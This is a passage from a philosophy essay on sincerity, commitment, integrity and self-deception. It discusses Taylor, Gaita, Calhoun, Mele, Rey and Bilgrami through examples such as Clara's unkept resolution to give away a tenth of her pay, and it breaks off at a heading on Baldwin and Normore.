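Premise 2 is the easiest to doubt. Taylor writes that someone who changes his commitments without seeing a reason "does not count as having been committed at all". But perhaps Owen was committed to the hospice for three days and then stopped being committed. While his enthusiasm lasted, he had no reservations, and he would have been offended if anyone had called it a mood.

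Other philosophers use the word in ways that support this objection. Hinchman counts every choice, intention and resolution as a practical commitment, and says it is not obvious how anyone could make a commitment "to yourself" insincerely. In this sense, Owen committed himself as soon as he resolved to go. Golden holds that people can lack integrity because they are committed to the right things in the wrong way, for example frivolously. He could describe Owen as frivolously committed.

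Some of this disagreement is about what "commitment" means. Choosing a sandwich is a commitment in Hinchman's sense, but it isn't a lasting stand. Owen did resolve, and the question is whether he also acquired the lasting stand that resolving is supposed to begin.

Timing raises a harder problem. If Owen forgets the hospice on Thursday, it is odd to say that his forgetting made him uncommitted on Monday. Suppose another man made the same resolution after the same talk and was killed on Tuesday. He neither kept the resolution nor dropped it, yet he may well have been committed.

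Taylor can answer this if commitment consists largely of dispositions. On Monday each man either had or lacked a tendency to keep his Sundays free, to be bothered if he missed one, and to want a reason before he gave up. What Owen did later is evidence of his state on Monday, but it did not change that state. Nobody will ever have such evidence about the other man.

Even so, Taylor's wording is too strong. A woman might canvass for a political party for thirty years and turn down two promotions to keep her evenings free, then move to another city and drift away from politics without ever seeing a reason to. By Taylor's rule she was never committed, which is very hard to believe. More plausibly, she was committed for decades and her commitment wore out.

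Premise 2 should therefore require only that a committed person tends to resist giving up without a reason. The canvasser had this tendency for thirty years and eventually lost it. Owen never had it, if only the mood of the evening kept him interested, and Ruth has no such tendency about strikes. The argument still works with the weaker premise, though it leaves some cases unclear. If a man visits the hospice for five months and then lets the visits lapse, it may be impossible to say whether he lost a commitment or never quite had one.

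### Gaita's response

Gaita agrees with Taylor that people can vow sincerely without being committed, but disagrees about what is wrong with them. Their dispute centres on Criseyde, the heroine of Chaucer's poem *Troilus and Criseyde*. She swears to be faithful to Troilus for ever. Then she joins the Greeks, who are at war with his city, and takes Diomede as her lover, assuring herself that "to Diomede at least I will be true".

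Taylor treats this as a loss of integrity through self-deception. To keep thinking of herself as faithful, Criseyde has to blot out her life with Troilus, which separates her memories into compartments. Taylor concludes that a person of integrity must be under the "due" influence of her past, a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Richard Wollheim.

Gaita answers that Criseyde "had no integrity to lose". Her turning to Diomede after ten days or so "revealed that faithful she had never been". He can recall nothing in Chaucer to show that she suppressed her memories. The poem supports him on this, since Criseyde laments that she has been false to Troilus just before she resolves to be true to Diomede. Gaita thinks she need only be foolish, like people who tearfully vow "till death do us part" for the fifth time and invite the previous four husbands to the wedding.

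Gaita's bride has hidden nothing from herself, since she knows about the four husbands and has invited them to the wedding. If she is sincere and uncommitted, then a person can be wrong about her own commitment without the effort Casaubon makes to stay ignorant. Gaita's example therefore supports Taylor's conclusion about sincerity but counts against her claim that self-deception is the fundamental case. Gaita blames the bride's lazy self-indulgence, which he contrasts with a serious and truthful relation to one's own life.

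Taylor's verdict that Criseyde was not committed to Troilus is less secure than the verdict on the bride. Ten days is a short time, but Criseyde is alone in an enemy camp and needs protection. If that gave her a reason to accept Diomede, she may have been committed to Troilus until then. Taylor would reply that someone who is faithful only while it is easy is not committed to fidelity.

Gaita also argues that people can have integrity without an undivided self. He imagines a man whose mental illness has left him deeply confused about his past. The man patiently tries to understand it, and when his delusions wreck his progress, he starts again. Another man is the child of two cultures whose conflict affects everything important in his character, sometimes creatively and sometimes not. It would be odd to call either man's life unified, but both face their lives truthfully, and Gaita regards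 both as people of integrity. He adds that he does not know what would be at issue if Taylor denied this, so the disagreement may partly be about how to use the word "integrity".

The two men also help distinguish inner conflict from lack of commitment. The man with two cultures might be torn about how to honour his parents and still be deeply committed to honouring them. Ruth feels no conflict at all, because she never considers the views she holds on Fridays together with the ones she holds on Sundays.

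Gaita's other objection is to Taylor's claim that a person of integrity will not be tempted to act in certain ways, because she will not even consider the reasons for doing so. Gaita imagines a man who comes home from three months of climbing in the Himalayas and finds a friend's wife, whom he has long desired, in his bed. He sees that pleasure is no reason for adultery, so he has no reasons to weigh, but he is tempted anyway. Gaita also describes a man tormented by a deep love for a woman he cannot honourably go to. His need for her does not fade, however clearly he sees his situation.

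Gaita seems right about this, and Taylor's argument about sincerity is unaffected if he is. In her own example, the weak-willed person gives in to temptation and still has commitments. If temptation ruled out commitment, then whenever Nadia wanted a steak, she would not be committed to avoiding meat, and commitments could never serve their main purpose of guiding people when they are tempted.

### Calhoun's objections to theories of integrity

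Calhoun (1995), in *Standing for something*, criticizes theories of integrity like Taylor's. On the integrated-self picture, integrity means uniting the parts of oneself into a whole. On the identity picture, it means fidelity to the projects and principles that make up one's core identity. (She also discusses a "clean hands" picture, on which a person of integrity refuses to take part in evil.) Calhoun objects that these theories replace integrity with something else, such as the conditions for being a unified agent or for remaining the same self. She also objects that they treat integrity as a purely personal virtue, when it is also a social one.

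According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Calhoun argues against the integrated-self picture that becoming wholehearted can undermine integrity. A person with a complicated life may have good reasons not to resolve her conflicts neatly, because she could do so only by withdrawing from parts of life that make real claims on her. Gaita's man with two cultures, for example, might resolve his conflict by never visiting one side of his family again. Calhoun also objects to the identity picture, since we expect integrity in small matters as well as central ones. Someone who cheats on his travel expenses shows a lack of integrity, even if money has nothing to do with his identity.

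These objections damage Taylor's theory of integrity. If a person can have integrity while she is divided, integrity cannot consist in keeping the self intact. The objections also weaken Taylor's explanation of Casaubon, since his being divided would no longer be enough to show what is wrong with him. Von Eschenbach nevertheless defends a combination of the two pictures, in which a person's principles and actions must fit together and she must also identify with them.

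Taylor's point about sincerity still holds, because it concerns what commitment requires. Revising the theory of integrity would not make Owen committed to the hospice. Her point also creates a further difficulty for the identity picture. The encyclopedia's entry notes that people can identify with commitments superficially or through self-deception, and that we are unlikely to credit someone with integrity for holding true to a false picture of himself. Casaubon, for example, is extremely loyal to his picture of himself as a scholar, and that loyalty keeps him from learning German.

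Calhoun herself proposes that people of integrity stand before others for what, in their best judgment, is worth doing. They treat their views as something that ought to matter to other people who are also trying to work out how to live. Lying about one's views, hiding them, recanting under pressure or pandering to views one thinks are bad would usually show a lack of integrity.

Ruth does none of these things. She says what she thinks on both Friday and Sunday, and at lunch she doesn't think her father-in-law's views are bad. If her best judgment is whatever she sincerely believes at the time, she stands up for it on both days. To deny that she has integrity, Calhoun has to say that a best judgment is more settled than a sincere opinion, which is close to what Taylor says about conviction. Calhoun could add that Ruth doesn't help the people she talks to, because she only repeats their own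 opinions to them.

Weithman (1995), reviewing Calhoun's article, finds it odd that on her account, acting with integrity in a marriage would mean standing by a judgment about the importance of fidelity rather than simply standing by one's spouse. The difference matters for sincere people like Gaita's bride, who may firmly believe that fidelity is important and defend that belief in front of all her guests without ever having been committed to any of the five men.

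## How self-deception about one's convictions works

Mr Casaubon goes on believing that he is devoted to scholarship, although he could learn German, and Clara goes on believing that she is committed to giving away a tenth of her pay, although she could open her bank statements. A theory of self-deception has to explain how a wish can sustain such beliefs when the evidence against them is so close at hand.

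The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description in which a self-deceived person, because of some motive or emotion, seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence against it. She may also behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers disagree about almost everything else, including whether she deceives herself on purpose and whether she really has the belief.

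### Two puzzles

Modelling self-deception on deceiving someone else leads to difficulties. A man who lies about the mileage of a car he is selling knows the true figure, while the buyer believes a false one. If Clara deceives herself in the same way, she is both deceiver and victim, so she believes both that she is not committed to giving a tenth and that she is. It is hard to see how anyone could hold both beliefs at once, and philosophers call this the static puzzle.

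The dynamic puzzle is how Clara could deceive herself. The seller's lie works because the buyer doesn't know the seller's plan. Clara would know her own plan, and a plan to fool someone seems bound to fail if the victim knows about it. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible.

People can sometimes avoid both puzzles by letting enough time pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal acts and plants false ones, expecting to forget what she has done. When investigators arrive a year later, she has forgotten, and she believes her own forgeries and concludes that she is innocent. She never holds both beliefs at once, and her plan works because her memory fades. Clara could similarly write false entries in an old diary, but she has done nothing so elaborate, and neither have most people who deceive themselves.

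### A divided mind

Donald Davidson still modeled self-deception on deceiving someone else, but he dropped the assumption that a person's mind is fully integrated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that he distinguished believing two contradictory propositions from believing a contradiction. Clara might believe that she is committed and also believe that she is not, as long as something in her mind keeps her from putting the two beliefs together in a single thought. Davidson compared such a mind to a brain with a lobotomy, perhaps a self-inflicted one.

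In his account, the unwelcome belief causes and sustains the welcome one. Clara is distressed to recognize that she is not committed, so she looks for evidence that she is. This would explain how she leaves unopened exactly those bank statements that would embarrass her, since she would have some idea of what is in them.

Davidson denied that these divisions create several agents within one person, but David Pears was sometimes willing to treat the deceiving part as something like an agent. Krstić objects in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) that if one part of a person deceives another part, nobody has deceived herself. A weaker division makes this objection less pressing but leaves it unclear how Clara could carry out a strategy she knows nothing about. Even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional generally agree that theorists should not invent mental divisions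 that nothing else in psychology requires.

### Bias without a plan

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, rejects the model itself. He once told his son that the son's keys were on his desk, wrongly believing they were. He deceived his son in the sense of causing him to believe something false, without intending to or knowing the truth. People can also deceive themselves in this sense, without planning to and without first believing the truth.

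Mele gives four conditions that are together sufficient for deceiving oneself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person's motives bias how she treats evidence that bears on the belief, or seems to.
3. This biased treatment causes her to acquire the belief, and does so in a normal way, without a freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

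Clara meets these conditions if her wish to be generous makes her misread her own record, even if she never thought "I'm not really committed" and then hid that thought from herself.

Critics doubt that this explains why many self-deceived people are uneasy. Ellen, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, and an email from her teacher fills her with dread. The critics think she must know she is doing badly. Mele replies that a suspicion is enough to explain her dread. Ellen can believe her marks are good while thinking there is a fair chance they aren't. This seems right for many cases, since people often dread opening an envelope without knowing what is inside.

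It is harder to explain why wishes bias people's beliefs only some of the time. One explanation is that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would harm them more. Josh loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that its makers exploit farmers, so he needs a lot of evidence to believe that they do. If he worked for a fair-trade campaign and stood to lose his credibility, the same wish would mislead him less. José Luis Bermúdez objects that people often don't deceive themselves even when the consequences of error favour doing so. He is right that the explanation is incomplete, but so is his own appeal to intentions, because it doesn't explain why people form the intention to deceive themselves on some occasions and not on others.

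Richard Holton raises a different objection. Someone could admit to ignoring certain facts because she wants to keep a cherished belief. She would be wilfully ignorant but not deceived about herself. Mele later added that the self-deceived person reaches her belief by reflective, critical reasoning and is wrong to think she reasoned properly. If Clara says she has thought hard about her giving and concluded that she is committed, she makes this further mistake.

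Krstić thinks that Mele's account still turns self-deception into a mere mistake. He proposes that people deceive themselves when they are misled by something they do whose function is to mislead, whether or not they know it has this function. A man who fails at his job may blame his boss and realize that this makes him feel better, without realizing that it does so by misleading him. This proposal captures the sense that Clara's excuses have a purpose, but it is less clear what gives a private excuse its function. Krstić appeals to natural selection or a similar process, so he would have to show that such a process has kept Clara's excuses in use.

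### A false belief about one's own mind

Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández explain self-deception as a mistake about what one believes. In Funkhouser's main example, a wife has ample evidence that her husband Tony is having an affair with her friend. She tells everyone that he is faithful, but she avoids driving past the friend's house when he might be there. Funkhouser takes this avoidance to show that she believes Tony is unfaithful. She also has a false second-order belief, that she believes he is faithful. These two beliefs don't contradict each other, because one is about Tony and the other is about her own mind.

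On this view, a person who falsely believes she holds a conviction is the central case of self-deception. She credits herself with an attitude she doesn't have, as Funkhouser and Fernández think the wife does. Akeel Bilgrami, who defends the authority thesis, would say that such a person has both the attitude she avows and a conflicting one that she doesn't know about.

Clara's case differs from the wife's because Clara lacks a commitment, not the belief that people should give away a tenth of their pay. This difference helps answer Kevin Lynch's objection that people who know an unwelcome truth and avoid thinking about it are hardly deceived. That may be true of the wife, but Clara need not know any such truth. She can simply be wrong about herself. Mele could describe her the same way, since the false belief in his account can be about oneself.

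The philosopher Graham Hubbs asks what would happen if the wife's friends told her that she insists on Tony's faithfulness only because she can't bear to think otherwise. She would probably laugh this off too, and so resist the correct explanation of her own state of mind as well as the evidence about Tony. Hubbs argues that Funkhouser and Fernández cannot account for this. They explain why she avoids the friend's street by saying that she believes Tony is having an affair. By the same reasoning, if she avoids the fact that her belief about her own mind is unwarranted, she must believe that it is unwarranted. But she also believes that it is warranted, or she would give it up. The theory was supposed to remove contradictory beliefs, but here it leaves her with contradictory beliefs about one of her own beliefs.

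Funkhouser could answer, as Mele does, that the woman only suspects her belief is unwarranted. But a suspicion could also explain why she avoids the friend's street, which would leave less reason to deny that she believes Tony is faithful.

Hubbs himself argues that self-deceived people confuse two kinds of satisfaction. A belief can satisfy because it makes sense of things, as the solution to a detective story does. It can also satisfy as praise does, which Hubbs calls "thumotic", from the Greek word for spirit. When Clara thinks of herself as a committed giver, the thought feels right to her, and she takes that feeling as a sign that the thought is true. Much of the feeling is the pleasure of being someone others would admire. If a friend says she holds the belief because she enjoys it, she will sincerely deny this and mention the six months in the last five years when she did give a tenth.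 The explanation suits convictions well because people often admire those who have them. But Hubbs admits that his distinction is rough, and it would be hard to find out which kind of satisfaction Clara feels.

### How Clara keeps her belief

The process starts with a wish to be a certain kind of person. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, says that people very commonly deceive themselves because they want to see their conduct as morally justified. Adam Smith made a similar observation in the eighteenth century, comparing someone who looks honestly at his own conduct to a surgeon who operates on himself with a steady hand. Mele quotes surveys in which 25% of high school seniors put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others, and 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. These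 surveys show that people overrate themselves, but they don't prove that wishing is the cause, because people may just know more about their own good points than about other people's.

Clara also pays more attention to some months than to others. She remembers the six payments because charities thanked her for them and she told her sister about one. She barely remembers the other 54 paydays, because nothing happened on them. Psychologists have found that people recall vivid information more easily than dull information, and that they look for evidence that would confirm an idea more than for evidence against it. Both tendencies can occur without any motive, but Mele suggests that a wish can also trigger them, for instance by making welcome facts more vivid. Clara's wish may also lead her to ask herself whether she has given money away, and she can easily think of occasions when she did.

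Clara may even give money partly to reassure herself. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told one group that a higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and another group that a lower tolerance was. In a second trial, people tended to change their times in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of those who denied it also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele replies that the results can be explained without this extra belief. Clara could similarly donate to feel generous while sincerely thinking that she did it because of her principle.

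When she does notice a lapse, she can reinterpret it. She decides that January doesn't count because of the heating bill, and that buying lunch in March for a friend who was out of work was a kind of giving. She may even take her guilt about April as proof that she is committed, which is a reasonable argument if the guilt makes her try harder in May. The evidence for motivated reinterpretation is fairly strong. Ziva Kunda gave 161 students an article saying that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men, who were not at risk, showed no such pattern. When the article described the danger as modest, the two groups of women were equally convinced. Kunda's study was about health, so it doesn't directly show that people treat evidence about their own character in the same way.

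Clara could test her commitment by setting up a standing order for a tenth of her pay and seeing whether she leaves it running or cancels it. She has been meaning to do this for years. She may be avoiding the test, or she may just dislike filling in bank forms. Ellen avoids her test results, and Krstić mentions a mother who deceives herself about her son's smoking pot and stops cleaning his room, where she might find it. Avoiding a test is safer for the belief than misreading the result, because there is no result to misread. Philosophers support this step mainly with examples like these, which are believable but don't show how common such avoidance is.

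Other people can also help Clara deceive herself. Wehofsits discusses Roy Dings's distinction between choosing like-minded company and making one's company like-minded. Clara does the first if she spends her time with friends who all call themselves generous and never mention sums. Everyone in such a group has a reason not to ask about them. In Dings's example of the second, Eleanor drops the names of well-known authors to impress people, and their reactions help her believe that she is highly intellectual. Sometimes the others don't believe what they say, as when employees who need their jobs tell a despotic boss that he is brilliant. Wehofsits argues from everyday experience and psychological studies that such support is plausible, but the details remain uncertain, and Dings's distinction is meant partly to help researchers investigate the different mechanisms.

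### Lies, hypocrisy and honest mistakes

When Clara tells a colleague that she is committed to giving a tenth, she says something false, but she isn't lying. Wehofsits argues that deceiving another person requires intending to deceive them and knowing that you aren't convinced of what you are getting them to believe. Clara mistakenly believes that she has the commitment. She may still be partly responsible for misleading her colleague, much as a drunk driver is responsible for an accident because he chose to drink. Victor, the hypocritical shopkeeper who clears ponds to impress his customers, doesn't hold a mistaken belief of this kind about himself.

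People can move from lying about their convictions to deceiving themselves about them. Suppose Victor pretends to be a conservationist and is praised so often that he begins to think he is one. The more he believes it, the less he is lying. Conversely, if Eleanor knew clearly that she was bluffing, other people's admiration would do little to convince her that she was an intellectual. Wehofsits concludes that it is hard to explain how deliberately deceiving others could support self-deception, even though the two often seem to go together.

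An honest mistake doesn't depend on a motive, so if the bank had dropped Clara's payments, one look at a statement would change her mind. If she is deceiving herself, she is more likely to find a new reason why the missing months don't count. This test isn't perfect, because people also defend honest mistakes out of pride.

### Georges Rey on belief in God

In *Meta-atheism*, Rey (2009) suggests that many Western adults who know some standard science and sincerely say they believe in God are deceiving themselves, and that at some level they believe there is no God. He doesn't think they are lying, stupid or mad, and he says he can't establish his hypothesis. He distinguishes what people avow, including what they consciously think, from what they actually believe, so his view is close to Funkhouser's.

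One of Rey's arguments depends on his atheism. He thinks the reasons for atheism are so obvious that anyone with an ordinary education must know at some level that those reasons are good. People who think the question is open will not accept this, and even an atheist can doubt it, since people often honestly fail to see what others find obvious.

His other arguments concern how people treat religious claims. Someone who believes that a murder suspect caught a flight will think it relevant to ask how he got to the airport in time. When Rey asks believers how God's saying "Let there be light" produced light, they giggle, appeal to mystery or say that the story isn't literal. He compares his question to asking what Hamlet had for breakfast. He also points out that people who pray for the sick don't expect prayer to cure a wooden leg.

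Rey's best-known argument is about grief. He imagines a couple who are both seriously ill. In one version, the wife goes to a luxurious convalescent hospital, where her husband will join her in two years. In the other, she is about to die, and he expects to die two years later. Rey argues that if the husband really believed in heaven, he should be at least as glad for her in the second version as in the first, yet he would probably mourn like anyone else.

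Rey thinks people have many motives for this self-deception, including loyalty to their families, reluctance to change a public position, and the comfort of childhood stories. Loyalty can make ignoring evidence seem like a virtue, as when a father keeps faith in his son's honesty despite what the police say. A group may also stay together more easily if no evidence could refute the claims that unite it.

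Rey quotes a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* that bears more directly on commitment. Mill wrote that hardly one Christian in a thousand guides his conduct by the New Testament's teachings about wealth, judging others and loving one's neighbour, though Christians are not insincere in saying they believe them. Whether a person is committed to these teachings is a separate question from whether God exists. A man could be certain that God exists and have no settled intention of giving anything to the poor, and another could visit prisoners every week for religious reasons while unsure that anyone hears his prayers.

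Hill replies to the argument from grief and fear in *Why People Who Believe in God Fear Death*. The argument is open to objection, because people can be afraid on a glass floor they know will hold them, and parents cry at the airport when a daughter leaves for a better life abroad. Rey's two versions also differ in an important way, because a husband can telephone a hospital. Rey's argument would be stronger if believers mourned exactly as if they expected never to see the dead person again.

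*Rey's Meta-Atheism* (2005), a response to Rey's earlier work, argues that anyone studying religiousness should look at its links to emotion and identity. People often say that they are Catholics or Muslims, and prophets ask them to open their hearts. If "I believe in God" partly expresses who someone is, she could say it sincerely without ever having thought much about the evidence.

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, offers a more systematic alternative, arguing that religious credence is a different attitude from factual belief. Factual beliefs operate in every practical setting, govern other attitudes such as imagining, and give way to evidence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Religion as Make-Believe*, a review of his later book, gives the example of believing there is beer in the fridge. Anyone who sees the beer can't help believing it is there, and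 she stops believing it if she looks again and the beer is gone. Religious credence, by contrast, is in some sense voluntary, and factual evidence doesn't remove it. Van Leeuwen adds that people feel they ought to have it, that they can elaborate on it freely, and that special authorities can influence it.

If Van Leeuwen is right, Rey's observations may show that many religious people lack a factual belief in God, but not that they secretly believe there is no God. A widow with a religious credence in heaven might grieve without deceiving herself. She would be wrong about her own mind only if she thought her attitude to heaven was the same kind as her belief that there is beer in her fridge, and she has probably never compared the two. Leng similarly suggests in *Is the Pope Catholic?* that many people who call themselves theists make believe that there is a God and do not fully believe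 it.

Van Leeuwen's distinction is controversial. Some people refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds and die as a result, and it is hard to see how a factual belief could have guided them more firmly. Neil Levy argues that factual and religious beliefs both shift according to how intuitive they are and how easily they come to mind. Van Leeuwen rejects this view in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. *Religious credences as hinges* (2025) compares religious credences to what some epistemologists call hinges, basic assumptions on which other inquiries depend, and argues that this changes how rational we should judge them to be.

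Rey makes a good case that some sincere avowals of religious belief don't report ordinary factual beliefs. He has much less support for his claim that people who make these avowals believe the opposite of what they say. To show that a particular churchgoer is deceiving himself, one would need evidence that he has a motive for his mistake and that the motive affects how he treats the facts.

### How self-deception ends

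In *Undeceiving Ourselves*, Orlandi (2020) observes that philosophers have written a great deal about how people come to deceive themselves but very little about how they stop.

Self-deception can end through what Orlandi calls affective tipping, in which evidence against the belief builds up until the person finds resisting the evidence more distressing than accepting it. Or another incentive may outweigh the comfort of the belief, as it might for Josh if he joined the fair-trade campaign. If Clara became treasurer of a charity that published its officers' donations, she would have a strong reason to find out what she had given.

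Orlandi thinks a desirable way out of self-deception should also involve self-reflection and help people avoid deceiving themselves again. In her theory, a self-deceived person has a belief that conflicts with their own standards for what to believe, so they can recognize the conflict themselves. Clara, for instance, might insist that an auditor should examine a charity's accounts and not just ask its director how generous he feels. She could then notice that she has never looked at her own accounts.

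When other people help sustain someone's false belief about their convictions, that person may need different company to question it. Ronald de Sousa, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, recommends "consciousness-raising", meaning critically reviewing one's assumptions and describing one's situation in new terms. He was writing about emotions shaped by stereotypes, such as anger that a man experiences as indignation and a woman as guilty frustration. Clara might do something similar by asking her friends how much they actually give, though this might end some of the friendships.

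Once the wife in Funkhouser's example admits the truth about Tony, she can't make him faithful by changing her mind. Clara can stop believing that she is committed, but she can also set up the standing order and try to become committed. The danger is that she will make a fresh resolution, feel that she has been committed all along, and never call the bank.

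## Can a sincere belief in one's own commitment be false?

If Clara is deceiving herself, she falsely believes that she is committed to giving away a tenth of her pay. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, argues that nobody can have a false belief of this kind. The paper summarizes his 2006 book and opens a symposium in which Thomas Baldwin and Calvin Normore criticize it and Bilgrami replies.

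Bilgrami's version of the authority thesis is that anyone who believes that she believes or desires something does believe or desire it. Jackman's *Transparency, Responsibility, and Self-Knowledge* quotes a passage from Bilgrami's book that introduces this only as a presumption. According to Bar-On's *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a review of the book, Bilgrami hopes to show that the thesis is conceptually necessary. He grants that people deceive themselves all the time but denies that this makes their beliefs about their own attitudes false.

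### Commitments as norms

Bilgrami begins with an ambiguity in words like "desire". A man who says he wants a cigarette may mean that he has an urge to smoke, or he may mean that he ought to smoke. If both are true of him, he has two states of mind that share a name. Beliefs also come in two kinds. Someone who believes there is a table in front of her may tend to walk around it. She also ought to believe that there is something in front of her, and that she will hurt herself if she runs into it, whether or not these thoughts ever occur to her. Bilgrami calls the urges and tendencies dispositions and the normative states commitments.

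Failing to act in the expected way is stronger evidence against having a disposition than against having a commitment. If a man sits calmly through one traffic jam after another, he probably has no disposition to lose his temper in traffic. But a commitment sets a standard, and people often fall short of standards they accept. Bilgrami says that someone can frequently fail to live up to a commitment and still have it. After a failure, the commitment requires her to try to do better, perhaps by cultivating the dispositions she lacks. He allows that commitments cause actions, but he doesn't think that her failure to act threatens to refute the claim that she has the commitment.

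Bilgrami also argues that people must know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment without knowing that she has it. He calls this "transparency", a word other philosophers use for a method of finding out what one believes. Transparency means that anyone who has a commitment believes she has it. Authority is the converse claim that anyone who believes she has a commitment does have it.

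Bilgrami claims authority only for beliefs about commitments, and agrees that people are often wrong about their dispositions. His case therefore depends on whether someone can have a commitment while her dispositions conflict with it.

### The woman who believes that she is well

Bilgrami's main example is a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine. Her friends can see from her behaviour that she is very anxious about it, but she doesn't recognize the behaviour as anxious. The simple diagnosis is that she is wrong about what she believes.

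Bilgrami rejects this diagnosis. He thinks she does believe that her health is fine, so her belief about herself is true. But she also believes that she is ill, or might be, without knowing that she believes this. Perhaps she has suppressed the thought because it upsets her, or because she is too busy to be ill. She lacks transparency because she knows about only one of her two inconsistent beliefs.

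Bilgrami answers that accusing her of contradicting herself just to save a theory would be unfair only if nothing explained the contradiction. People can easily hold inconsistent beliefs if they are unaware of one of them or have never considered the two together.

The simple diagnosis fits her behaviour too, so he still needs a reason to credit her with the belief that she is well. His reason is that her behaviour shows only her dispositions. To find out whether she has the commitment, we have to ask what she would do if she noticed the conflict. Suppose her sister points out that she takes her pulse ten times a day. If she says this is silly, because nothing is wrong with her, and tries to stop, she is treating her belief that she is well as a standard for her conduct, and it would be odd to insist that she never believed it.

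She might instead burst into tears and make a doctor's appointment. She would then be giving up the belief, whereas Bilgrami's test requires her to try to live up to it. By that test she lacked the commitment, although until her sister spoke she may have talked and felt just like the woman who laughed at herself. Bilgrami could reply that the conversation gave her new evidence about her health, and that his test assumes her evidence stays the same. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the test hard to apply to self-deceived people, because whatever makes them notice their behaviour may also make them doubt the belief.

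### From sincerity to truth

The argument for authority connects this test with sincerity. In outline it is:

1. If a person believes that she has a commitment, then she is sincere when she avows it.
2. She is sincere only if she is prepared to accept criticism for failing to live up to the commitment, and to try to do better.
3. If she is prepared to do these things, she has the commitment.
4. Therefore, if a person believes that she has a commitment, she has it.

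She does not need to know that she is failing, as long as she would respond in this way if she became aware of it. An insincere avowal is not a counterexample, because it does not express such a belief.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Bilgrami defends this step by asking how we could establish that the anxious woman is sincere, given how she behaves. He thinks only her preparedness could show this: "What else could establish its sincerity?"

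Other evidence could distinguish Clara from a liar. Victor, the shopkeeper who pretends to be a conservationist, might tell his wife the truth, whereas Clara tells everyone the same thing. Suppose she also writes in a private diary that she is committed to giving a tenth, and is astonished when she adds up her bank statements and gets 1%. A liar would have no reason to write the diary and would not be astonished by the total. All of this is evidence that she believes she is committed, and we can have it before we know what she will do about the total.

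Bilgrami would also need more than shared evidence. If a high temperature were a doctor's only evidence of both a fever and an infection, the patient could still have a fever without an infection. Similarly, even if Clara's preparedness were our best evidence of both her sincerity and her commitment, she might be sincere without being committed.

Owen promised to visit a hospice every Sunday and soon forgot, an example of what Taylor calls shallow sincerity. Bilgrami could call Owen insincere, but this seems false, since Owen had no wish to mislead anyone. Bilgrami could instead say that Owen was briefly committed, because he was prepared to accept criticism on the evening he made the promise, but that would not be a lasting stand.

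Step 3 also has a smaller problem. *Knowing oneself in action*, a Boston University dissertation, distinguishes the commitments people hold from those they aspire to hold. Consider a man who has been late all his life and wants to become punctual. He thanks people for complaining and sets three alarms. He meets Bilgrami's condition, but he might say that he hopes to become committed to punctuality one day. If he is right, being prepared to do better is not enough for having the commitment.

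### Being wrong about how one would take criticism

Clara may say she would want someone to tell her if she were falling short. When her sister does tell her, Clara mentions the heating bill and changes the subject. People often misjudge how they would take criticism, partly because they imagine hearing it at a good moment from someone tactful.

This mistake is possible on Bilgrami's own account. He grants in a footnote that trying to do better may be the exercise of a second-order disposition, though he denies that this reduces commitments to dispositions. He does not claim that people's beliefs about their own dispositions are authoritative, so Clara can be wrong about whether she has this one.

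Bilgrami can accept this, because his argument requires only that anyone who believes she is committed has the preparedness, not that Clara can predict her own reactions. But if Clara turns out to lack the preparedness, he has to say that she never believed she was committed. He can't say that she only *thought* she believed it if the authority thesis also covers her beliefs about that belief, because then anyone who believes that she believes she is committed does believe it. He would have to deny that Clara had either belief, and it would be hard to explain what she was doing when she wrote her diary.

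### A thinner kind of commitment

Frankfurt and Taylor ask more of a committed person than Bilgrami does. Frankfurt expects her to keep her concern from fading, and Taylor expects her to act with some consistency or at least to know that she is failing to. Bilgrami requires only that she would respond well if she found out that she was failing.

Taylor and Bilgrami sometimes describe the same facts in different words. Taylor says that Mr Casaubon both identifies and does not identify with being a scholar. Bilgrami could say that Casaubon is committed to scholarship but has dispositions that conflict with it, provided that Casaubon would accept criticism if he saw what he was doing.

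Suppose a friend shows Clara her 60 bank statements. Clara is mortified, cancels her holiday and sets up a standing order that evening. Bilgrami would say that she had been committed all along but had failed to live up to her commitment. By Taylor's standard she was not committed, because for five years she neither gave consistently nor saw that she was failing to. They could still agree about everything that happened. Taylor's sense of the word would be more useful to a charity relying on Clara's money, and Bilgrami's to the friend deciding whether to show her the statements.

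Taylor and Bilgrami really disagree if Clara looks at the statements and explains them away with her usual excuses. Taylor can say that Clara sincerely believes something false about herself. Bilgrami has to say either that she is insincere, which the example rules out, or that she is still prepared to accept criticism despite appearances.

He has some grounds for the second answer. Clara doesn't think she has failed, so she hasn't refused criticism for a failure she recognizes. She might respond very well if she saw the matter clearly. But the more effectively she deceives herself, the less chance she has of seeing it clearly, and a defender could treat every criticism she rejects as a sign that she isn't yet aware of her failure. Her commitment would then depend entirely on how she would behave if she weren't deceiving herself. That may tell us something good about her, but it isn't what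 she tells her colleagues when she says she is committed to giving a tenth.

Clara could also accept the criticism completely, promise to do better, and do nothing before the next such conversation. Bilgrami says a committed person must try to do better as well as accept criticism, so it matters what counts as trying. If a tearful resolution is enough, Clara can be committed for decades without giving anything. If she has to do something that might work, such as calling the bank, then Bilgrami also requires her to act once she knows she is failing, and his position is closer to Taylor's than it first appears.

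### Baldwin and Normore

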